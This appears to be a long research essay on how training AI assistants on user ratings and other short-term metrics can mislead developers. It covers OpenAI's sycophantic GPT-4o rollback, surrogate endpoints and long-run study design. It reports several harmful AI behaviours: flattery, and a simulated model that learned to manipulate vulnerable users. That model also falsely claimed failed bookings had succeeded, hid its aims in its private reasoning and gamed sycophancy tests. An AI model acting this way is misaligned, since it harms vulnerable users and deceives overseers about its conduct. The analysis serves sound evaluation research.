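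The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. According to three employees, the team opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to HH noticed a problem that had not shown up in the metrics, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

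OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

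OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it blamed several changes that together had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The case therefore can't show how much harm the thumbs data did by themselves. Meta's experiment with hearts, in which an assistant learned to say goodbye at odd moments, isolates the effect of a signal better because the versions of the assistant differed only in the weight given to hearts.

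### Ratings and return visits were both misleading

Return visits can't correct the errors in ratings if the same thing inflates both, as flattery did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. This can happen even though people have less reason to come back to an assistant that flatters them but doesn't help them. Ratings and return visits also both favoured HH, the version that OpenAI soon withdrew.

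The evidence that HH was worse comes from users' complaints and OpenAI's own review. Nobody has published a comparison of how HH's users fared later, and the update was available for less than a week. The complaints were also short-term reactions, so one short-term signal corrected an error that another, the A/B test, had missed. The test may have missed it because it averaged over many ordinary conversations, where a little extra praise was welcome, while people online shared the most ridiculous examples.

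The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an earlier one because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are not evidence about HH specifically, and with hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis without the chatbot. OpenAI says the causal role of AI is still unclear. But some of these people had been using ChatGPT for hours every day, so they would have counted as successes on a measure of daily users.

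### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It can happen even if users keep reacting to answers exactly as they did before. Suppose that an answer's signal and its long-run value depend on two independent qualities:

signal = quality + flattery

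long-run value = quality − 0.5 × flattery

Among the answers that an assistant already writes, suppose quality has a variance of 4 and flattery a variance of 1. The signal then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and the long-run value a variance of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the correlation is:

3.5 / √(5 × 4.25) ≈ +0.76

A developer who checked the signal against past data would be very pleased, because the correlation they found would be higher than the pooled correlation between Mendeley readers and citations.

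Training changes the answers, however, and some changes are easier to make than others. Adding praise is easy, while making an answer more accurate may require knowledge the model doesn't have. Suppose that among the changes training can easily make, quality has a variance of only 0.2 and flattery still has a variance of 1. The correlation becomes:

(0.2 − 0.5) / √(1.2 × 0.45) ≈ −0.41

| | Existing answers | Changes training can easily make |
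|---|---|---|
| Share of the signal's variance due to quality | 80% | 17% |
| Correlation of signal with long-run value | +0.76 | −0.41 |
| Average difference in value per extra point of signal | +0.70 | −0.25 |

The signal is therefore good for choosing among existing answers but harmful as a training target. An A/B test scored on the signal would not reveal the harm, because training does raise the signal.

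In this example, training on the signal helps as long as the variance in quality is more than half the variance in flattery. That may be true early on, when a model makes many easily fixed mistakes. As those run out, more of the available improvement in the signal comes from flattery, so a reward that worked for several updates can start to do harm without any warning in the ratings.

The example can also show how extra feedback might weaken a reward that had kept flattery down. Suppose the total reward gives a weight of *w* to a sound measure equal to long-run value, and the rest to the users' signal. Each point of flattery then earns:

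−0.5*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 − 1.5*w*

Lowering *w* from 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to turn the model's penalty of 0.05 per point of flattery into a reward of 0.10. Long-run value keeps rising until *w* falls below 0.4, so flattery can increase for some time before it outweighs the gains in quality.

These numbers are invented, and real users eventually tire of praise. Training can also teach a model shortcuts other than flattery. Cursor's coding agent, for instance, avoided a lower score by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits.

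Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work that found sycophancy in models before this training, although a later test did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models. It also describes a study of 11 models in which, in 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same study found that existing preference data reward this agreement. If models learn sycophancy from ordinary text, feedback would only need to strengthen it, which is probably easier than teaching it from scratch.

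### How a model learned to target 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model learns directly from users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the responses. After each round, they trained the model to write more responses like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

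| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs | To encourage it |
| Making a booking when the system is down | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Asking whether to do something harmful | The good experience they had after doing it | To leave out the risks |
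| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a mixed population in which only 2% of users did so. The model could read a short memory of each user, with clues to whether they were in this vulnerable 2%. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

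One pair of examples uses the same opening message from a chef called Mateo, who has shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

A model earns the most reward by manipulating vulnerable users and giving everyone else good advice, because treating everyone the same way would earn less reward from one of the groups. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the model could often distinguish the two groups without any description of their character, from small differences in their first messages or from how they replied to its first response.

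Average scores barely change when a model harms only a small share of users. On two standard tests of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14 and 0.31, and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13 and 0.30. An A/B test would be no better at catching this harm, because the users who receive the harmful answers give them a thumbs-up.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the model trained on personal problems remained harmful even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. In one version its sycophancy scores still improved, to 0.06 and 0.24, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

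Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but had wondered whether subtitles would be tiring. The model replied that they could be, and that a shorter film might be a better start. A filter is less likely to recognise this kind of reply as harmful than it is to recognise an outright lie.

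When Williams and colleagues let models reason privately before answering, they found some signs of strategic manipulation. More often, the reasoning presented the rewarded action as good for the user. Developers who check a model's reasoning for bad intentions could therefore miss the problem.

### How far the simulation applies to real users

The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward and assumed the 2% figure, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward the same things. For comparison, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might not reward harmful advice, and people without those signs might reward it. It is unclear whether training would pick out a group as small as 0.07%.

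Real feedback is also much sparser, because most people never rate an answer, whereas every simulated conversation could supply a rating. Vulnerable users might be too rare among the raters to affect training, or they might rate unusually often because they are attached to the assistant. Companies also combine user feedback with other rewards, which could suppress the behaviour if given enough weight.

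The central assumption is still plausible. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on real people's judgments learned to mislead those people in lower-stakes tasks. Williams and colleagues argue that users are easier to exploit than paid raters, because an assistant may have a lot of information about a user but usually has none about a rater.

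A larger model might be better at following its safety training or better at identifying people it can manipulate. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they rewarded success over conversations of up to ten turns, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to unstable training.

### Manipulated tweets and citations

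Research metrics have also become targets. Self-citation is one of the simplest ways to raise a journal's impact factor. The impact factor is the number of citations in a year to the journal's articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles, so citing each of them once adds one point. In 2007, Schutte and Švec protested the way some countries used impact factors by publishing an editorial in *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, a speech and voice journal, that cited everything it had published in 2005 and 2006. The journal's impact factor rose from 0.66 to 1.44.

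Editors can also pressure authors to cite their journals. *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012) surveyed 6,672 researchers. About one in five said an editor had pressed them to cite the editor's journal without saying what their paper was missing. More than half said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for doing this.

Journals can hide the pattern by citing one another. Van Noorden (2013) reported in *Brazilian citation scheme outed* that editors of several Brazilian medical journals had arranged for review articles to cite hundreds of papers in each other's journals. Thomson Reuters, which then calculated impact factors, suspended those of four Brazilian journals for a year, along with those of ten other journals that showed similar patterns. The Brazilian editors had a strong motive because a government agency used impact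 factors to judge graduate programmes.

Individuals can buy citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Hazem Ibrahim, Fengyuan Liu and colleagues posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from a company that sells them in bulk.

Tweets are even easier to manufacture. *The Follower Factory*, a 2018 *New York Times* investigation, found that the company Devumi sold followers and retweets using at least 3.5 million automated accounts, though nobody knows how many of its customers wanted to promote a paper. Much of the empty activity around papers may not be an attempt to cheat. *The unbearable emptiness of tweeting* (Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues, 2017) examined tweets about dental research and found that many came from bots, centrally managed accounts and people posting mechanically. Accounts that thoughtfully selected and explained research produced less than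 10% of the tweets.

People who buy or trade citations know they are breaking the rules, so the threat of punishment can deter them. They also leave evidence, such as two journals that suddenly cite each other hundreds of times. Developers who train an assistant on ratings may have no intention of cheating, and the thumbs-up may all come from real users who meant them, in which case a search for fraud would find nothing.

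Training also changes the product, whereas buying a citation leaves the paper unchanged. It involves trying far more variations than an editor could, and an update can spread the result to hundreds of millions of people within two days. A closer parallel in science is an honest researcher who drifts towards surprising results and fashionable topics because those papers get cited. That drift also changes the work, but it takes years and happens one researcher at a time. However, developers can restore the previous version of a model in a day, an advantage that journals don't have.

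### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B test looked good. The last promise addresses the April mistake most directly, because the company had the testers' warning but did not act on it. The sycophancy tests were overdue. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

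OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The post also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and daily return was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

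OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. However, the system that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question still learns from signals that include users' preferences and their switches between models, along with measured correctness.

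OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the report that Low reproduces, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it balances such feedback with expert review and testing, and had adjusted its training to keep the feedback from having too much influence.

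### Is there evidence that the changes worked?

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

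The results from real users are more convincing because OpenAI did not choose the prompts. But they were preliminary, and the system card doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many sycophantic responses remained. The sycophancy score has also become a training target, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. If OpenAI used similar scores for training and evaluation, the model may partly have learned to avoid phrases the scoring system detects.

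A single score also doesn't show which kind of sycophancy has changed. A model could stop praising users excessively and still abandon a correct answer under pressure, repeat the user's opinions, or protect the user's self-image by offering validation, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for these three behaviours separately.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses falling short of OpenAI's standard became 65–80% less common, though the company again both set the standard and measured the result.

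Outside researchers also found improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI on emotional use of ChatGPT found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weaker at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests cover rare situations and provide little evidence about everyday flattery.

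Later models have continued to improve on some related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult test conversations about emotional reliance in users under 18. OpenAI cautions that these conversations don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

The broadest recent evidence, however, suggests that language models' tendency to agree with the user has become worse. Researchers at Stanford traced how the known weaknesses of these models have changed over the years, according to Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three had become worse, including the tendency to agree. The trend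 covers language models in general, so OpenAI may still have made real progress, but it seems less likely that the industry as a whole solved the problem after April 2025. Anyone can easily check a reference, and an invented one annoys the person who relied on it, but users have little reason to complain about agreement they welcome.

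## How can a short-term measure be tested as a stand-in for a long-run outcome?

The most dependable way to test a short-term measure is to run some experiments long enough to observe the long-run outcome, then check whether the changes that improved the measure also improved the outcome. A strong correlation between the two across users is not enough. On large online platforms, a change's effects usually have the same direction in short and long experiments, but the best-documented exceptions involve content quality. The outcomes measured are also nearly always commercial ones, such as activity. To learn whether an assistant benefits its users, a developer would have to measure that benefit directly, at least for a random sample of them.

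### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they replace it with a short-term measure called a surrogate. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live.

In one well-known failure, the short-term measure was irregular heartbeats. People who had more of them were more likely to die of heart problems, and a drug that reduced them was approved on that basis, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts. In a later trial called CAST, 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack received either a placebo or one of two such drugs. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.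 Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a short-term measure (the surrogate) that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for surrogate measures. Once we know a patient's history on the measure, knowing their treatment should not improve our forecast of the outcome. For an AI assistant, this would mean that if users react the same way in the first week, we would forecast the same outcomes for them three months later, whichever version they used. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes this standard as "very high, and probably unrealistic".

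### An example of the paradox

Suppose a developer randomly gives 2,000 students either the old version of a homework assistant or a new one that supplies answers more readily. After a week the students say whether they are satisfied, and at the end of term they take an exam without AI.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied after a week | 500 | 700 |
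| Satisfied students who pass | 400 (80%) | 420 (60%) |
| Other students who pass | 200 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| All students who pass | 600 (60%) | 510 (51%) |

With either version, satisfied students pass twice as often as the others. A developer who knew only the old version's pass rates would forecast that the new version raises the overall rate to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%, but the rate falls to 51%. Satisfaction fails Prentice's criterion in this example because equally satisfied students do worse with the new version. The new version weakens their learning in a way that their satisfaction doesn't reflect, much as the ordinary chatbot did in the Turkish maths trial.

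A surrogate can also be misleading when a hidden cause affects both it and the long-run outcome. People with a lot of free time may use an assistant heavily in their first week and still use it six months later, so early use predicts later use well. But daily reminders that increase early use don't give anyone more free time, so a forecast based on past users would overestimate the reminders' effect on later use. If the reminders also annoy people, early engagement can rise while retention falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this possibility.

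### Predicting outcomes and predicting effects

A measure can predict how individuals will fare without predicting how a treatment will affect them. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) give the example of breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Those with no tumour left afterwards had less than half the rate of later relapse, progression or death than the others had (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how often the tumour disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse, progression or death.

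Some early measures pass this harder test. In trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using disease-free survival could cut the wait for results roughly in half.

Buyse and colleagues give one explanation for such failures that also applies to assistants. Doctors who see that a tumour has survived may treat the patient more aggressively, which reduces the harm done by the weaker first treatment. Similarly, a user who gets an obviously bad answer may look for a better one elsewhere and end up well informed, but they have no reason to check a wrong answer that is convincing.

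The trials of tweeting papers were this harder kind of test. In Branch and colleagues' trial, promoting a paper doubled the number of tweets about it but did not detectably increase its citations.

### The surrogate index

A single signal rarely captures the whole effect of a change, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Analysts start with past users whose long-run outcomes are known, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from short-term measures and users' traits. They then apply the model to an experiment that has so far produced only the short-term measures. For a person with short-term measures *s* and traits *x*, the index is the expected long-run outcome *Y*:

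index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

In a randomized experiment, the estimated long-run effect is the average index with the new version minus the average index with the old one. Suppose that, among past users, the chance of a good outcome was 3 percentage points higher for each extra active day in the first week and 1 percentage point higher for each extra copied answer. If a new version adds an average of 0.5 active days and 2 copied answers per user, its predicted effect is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 percentage points.

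The prediction equals the true effect if three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | In plain words | How it could fail for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded assignment | No hidden cause affects both which version people get and how they fare | Keen users choose the new version themselves |
| Surrogacy | The whole effect passes through the short-term measures, and no hidden cause affects both the measures and the outcome | The new version weakens skills without changing users' early reactions |
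| Comparability | People with the same measures and traits fare equally well in the past data and in the experiment | Past users gave thumbs-up for accuracy, and new ones give them for flattery |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Researchers can't check surrogacy in an experiment that has no long-run outcomes yet, but using more measures can make it more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learned from informative ads that clicks predict purchases. A clickbait ad would attract clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks would overstate purchases. Adding the time people spend on the site would probably reveal part of that error.

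Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme. A randomized trial in Riverside County found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Athey's team tried to reproduce this figure from early data, using a model fitted to 13,725 people in three other places.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
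|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the average effect up to that point was nearly double the nine-year figure, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then shrank. The index was almost exactly right with six quarters of data but far too low with only one, and an analyst without the nine-year result would not have known how long to wait. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of which early measures have worked for which kinds of programme.

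The index also came close even though one of its assumptions failed a test. People in Riverside had slightly lower employment than people elsewhere with the same early records and traits. The error was small here but could be larger in other settings. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would fit any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang repeated the exercise with nine long-run trials in development economics and found that the index tended to be too low. We would expect this if some benefits arise in ways that early measures miss. In a commercial example, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue once it used more than a month of data. Targeting based on revenue from the first one to six months did not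 detectably improve on existing practice.

A statistical check can miss violations of surrogacy that seriously distort the results. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) simulated experiments with 10,000 users in which a fifth of the effect on the long-run outcome bypassed the surrogate. The surrogate index's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time, but the check flagged a problem in just 14% of the experiments. A larger experiment can detect smaller violations, but its intervals are also narrower, so smaller violations can make them miss the true effect.

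### What platforms have found

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most last between three days and three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what the industry knows about extrapolating from these experiments to long-run effects, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a short-run effect rarely changes sign in the long run. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

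The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,098 versions of the company's recommendation algorithms with their control groups. Conclusions from a surrogate index based on the first 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days of data about 95% of the time. Relying on the index would never have led Netflix to launch a version that proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

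The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and a rule that always answered "no clear difference" would have agreed that often. The early index identified 65% of the versions that the 63-day results justified launching, and the 63-day results confirmed 79% of the versions it would have launched. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement. Netflix may still be right to test quickly, since Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more experiments would make up for the missed launches, and two-week tests free up capacity for many more than that.

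The exceptions tend to involve changes to the quality or relevance of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's at three months |
| Facebook removed quality filters, including those against clickbait, for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% at one month | Activity lower after two years |
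| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining queries | Users came back less often |

The first two cases are thinly documented. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, trace the YouTube result to a quotation in a 2017 book, and the Facebook results to an internal document and a 2023 book. But all four cases fit the explanation that people click on clickbait or repeat a failed search straight away, and take much longer to lose confidence in the service.

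Most updates to an assistant change the quality of what users read, so these exceptions are probably a better guide for AI developers than the average Netflix test. One such update was a version of GPT-4o that an A/B test favoured but OpenAI soon withdrew.

Sigerson and colleagues also caution that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Participants thought reversals are overrepresented in published cases because they make interesting papers. But companies usually stop tests with large effects early, especially obviously harmful ones, so any later reversals of those effects would go unseen.

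Even rare reversals can matter. Chen simulated a company deciding on 200 small changes, then made 10% of them reverse sign. The number of harmful changes the company launched because of the index rose from about 0.2 to 3.2, though the index still produced more total benefit than a more cautious method. That trade may be acceptable when the harm is a little lost watch time, but less so when a user's mental health worsens.

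### The early version of the outcome

Workshop participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the outcome itself measured early. For example, a company can forecast how often people will use a service over six months from how often they use it in the first week. The early measure is often part of the long-run total, as at Netflix. The company also doesn't have to guess how one kind of behaviour translates into another, and staff can easily see why the measure changed. A complicated index may be more accurate, but staff may stop trusting it when nobody can explain it.

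The job-training results don't contradict this, because the workshop participants mostly cared whether short and long experiments lead to the same decision. The average effect so far was a badly wrong estimate of how much the programme helped, but the early employment figures correctly showed that it did help. Early versions of an outcome work less well for rare events, such as booking a holiday, and for radically new products.

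For an assistant, this suggests asking users about regret after a week to predict their regret after three months, or testing students the following Friday to predict their end-of-term results. Both take longer than counting thumbs-up but, unlike thumbs-up, are early measures of the outcome of interest.

### Learning a surrogate from experiments

Companies that combine several measures have to decide how much weight to give each one. They can estimate the weights by comparing users, or by checking in past experiments which early effects went with which later ones. The workshop participants preferred experiments, because active users differ from inactive ones in ways that no dataset fully records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates based on comparing users were often wrong about the long-run effect and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with extensive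 controls.

Netflix used 123 past tests to justify a new decision metric, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), and has since computed it for 257 tests. Few companies have that many suitable experiments. A company needs at least as many long experiments as it has measures to weight, and those experiments should resemble the changes it wants to judge. One workshop participant warned that if engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team may start sending notifications every seven days, which raises day-7 engagement in a way that none of the past experiments did.

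Experiments can also produce false links between short-run and long-run effects through shared noise. Suppose first-week use and six-month use have a correlation of 0.6 across users. By chance, one group in an experiment will contain slightly more heavy users than the other and will score higher on both measures. Across many experiments whose changes had no effect, the estimated short-run and long-run effects would therefore also have a correlation of about 0.6. If the real short-run and long-run effects varied as much as the noise but were unrelated to each other, the estimates would still have a correlation of about 0.3.

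Analysts can check whether noise links the short-run and long-run estimates by shuffling the group labels in past experiments. Shuffling removes any real effect, so any link that remains must come from noise. Analysts can remove that link by splitting each experiment's users at random into two halves, then estimating the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other. A group that happens to have more heavy users in one half is no more likely to have them in the other, so only real effects can produce a consistent link. Each estimate is noisier, however, because it uses only half the users.

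### From business outcomes to benefits for users

The long-run outcomes in these studies are mostly business measures such as watch time, active days and revenue. An early measure could pass every test so far and still predict only whether people will keep using the product. Two-week retention at Meta AI has the same limitation.

Surveys come closer to measuring benefit. In January 2026 Meta described how it asked random viewers of Facebook Reels, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and weighted the answers to correct for people who didn't respond. When Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests identified a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. But viewers answer right after watching, and Meta still judges the change largely by engagement and retention.

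Small changes in a question's wording can also affect the answers. Several experts told Cunningham and colleagues that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5.

Broad questions about wellbeing rarely detect the effect of a single product change. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 completed surveys in each group, and an effect of 0.02 requires about 39,000. Narrower questions, such as whether a teenager has received unwanted contact from strangers, are more sensitive. For an AI assistant, "Did the plan for your landlord dispute work?" should be more informative than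 "How satisfied are you with your life?"

Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) notes that researchers have studied an individual version of the surrogate paradox, in which a good early measure masks harm to particular people. A study of benefit therefore needs to choose groups that may be more vulnerable before seeing the results, and to analyze them separately.

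### A study design for an assistant

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update helps people more than the current version, and whether first-week signals would have predicted this correctly. It could randomly assign 100,000 people to each version and keep them on it for three months. The sample should include people who rarely open the assistant, because short experiments overrepresent heavy users. The developer would log everyone's first-week thumbs-up, copying, follow-up messages and return visits.

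At the start, it would also draw a random 20,000 people from each group and survey them briefly after one week and again after three months. The surveys would ask whether people acted on the assistant's advice, whether the problem is solved, and whether they would do the same again. They should also go by email to people who have stopped using the assistant. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) shows that a change can look good in the short run and neutral in the long run, yet lose value overall because users have left.

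The main outcome has to be measurable for everyone in the study. If the developer measured regret only among people who followed the advice, a more persuasive version would change who was in the comparison. A safer measure is the share of all respondents who acted on advice and regretted it. If 20% of people answer, the study would have 4,000 responses per group, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 10% to 12%. Because people who answer may differ from those who don't, the developer should also pay a small random group of non-respondents more to take part.

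People can't report errors they haven't noticed, so the study also needs outcome checks:

- Experts check the facts in a random sample of answers without knowing which version wrote them.
- For people who write code, a script measures how much of the assistant's code is still in use after three months and how often it needed fixing.
- Students take a short test without the assistant.

The developer can then use the survey results to correct predictions made from the early signals. Suppose a model based on first-week signals predicts that the update will raise the share of people with a solved problem by 4 percentage points among all 200,000 users. Among people with survey results, it predicts a gain of 5 points, but the measured gain is 1 point. The prediction was 4 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate for all users is 4 − 4 = 0. Chen recommends a refined version of this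 method that gives the predictions less weight when they are poor.

The correction works only if the people with measured outcomes are a representative sample. In one of Chen's simulations, the effect changed while users were still joining the experiment. Outcomes from the earliest fifth of users gave an estimate that was about 34% too low, while outcomes from a random fifth gave one that was off by about 2%. Survey non-response can cause similar errors, which is another reason to follow up with people who don't answer.

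The same data allow a test of Prentice's criterion. If people with the same first-week signals and traits fare worse with the update, the signals don't capture all of its effect. A pass in one study would be weaker evidence than a failure, because such checks often miss real problems. The developer would need to repeat the study for a range of updates and check whether those that improve the signals more also improve the outcomes more.

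Simulated users can't replace this work. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that they add another surrogate. The simulated clicks have to match real people's clicks, which then have to predict the long-run outcome.

### Cost, privacy and replaced models

The surveys would be fairly cheap. At $10 per completed survey, surveying 8,000 people twice would cost $160,000. Expert checks cost more per answer, and the developer has to maintain an old model for a small share of its users. If the update is better, those users go without it for three months. Sigerson and colleagues think running even a few long experiments is worth the money, work and delay, because nothing else can validate a surrogate.

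Rare harms require larger samples to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000, a study needs about 23,500 measured outcomes per group, roughly six times as many as the survey would provide. A developer could concentrate the follow-up on riskier conversations, as long as it selects them by what the user wrote before either version replied. Selecting them by the replies would make the two groups differ.

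Linking conversations to later events in people's lives also creates a privacy risk, especially for health, relationships and work. The developer should ask for consent to the follow-up before people try their assigned version, so that the version can't influence who agrees. The results would then apply only to people willing to take part. The developer can also collect less data. The code script could run on the user's computer and report only the share of lines that remain, and the survey could record whether a problem was solved without storing what it was.

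The hardest practical problem is that the developer may replace the update before the three months are over. The developer can keep a small group on each version after launch, but this works only if those versions stay fixed. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long-running tests keep adding changes to one group, so the final result reflects the whole sequence of changes and can't be attributed to any one of them.

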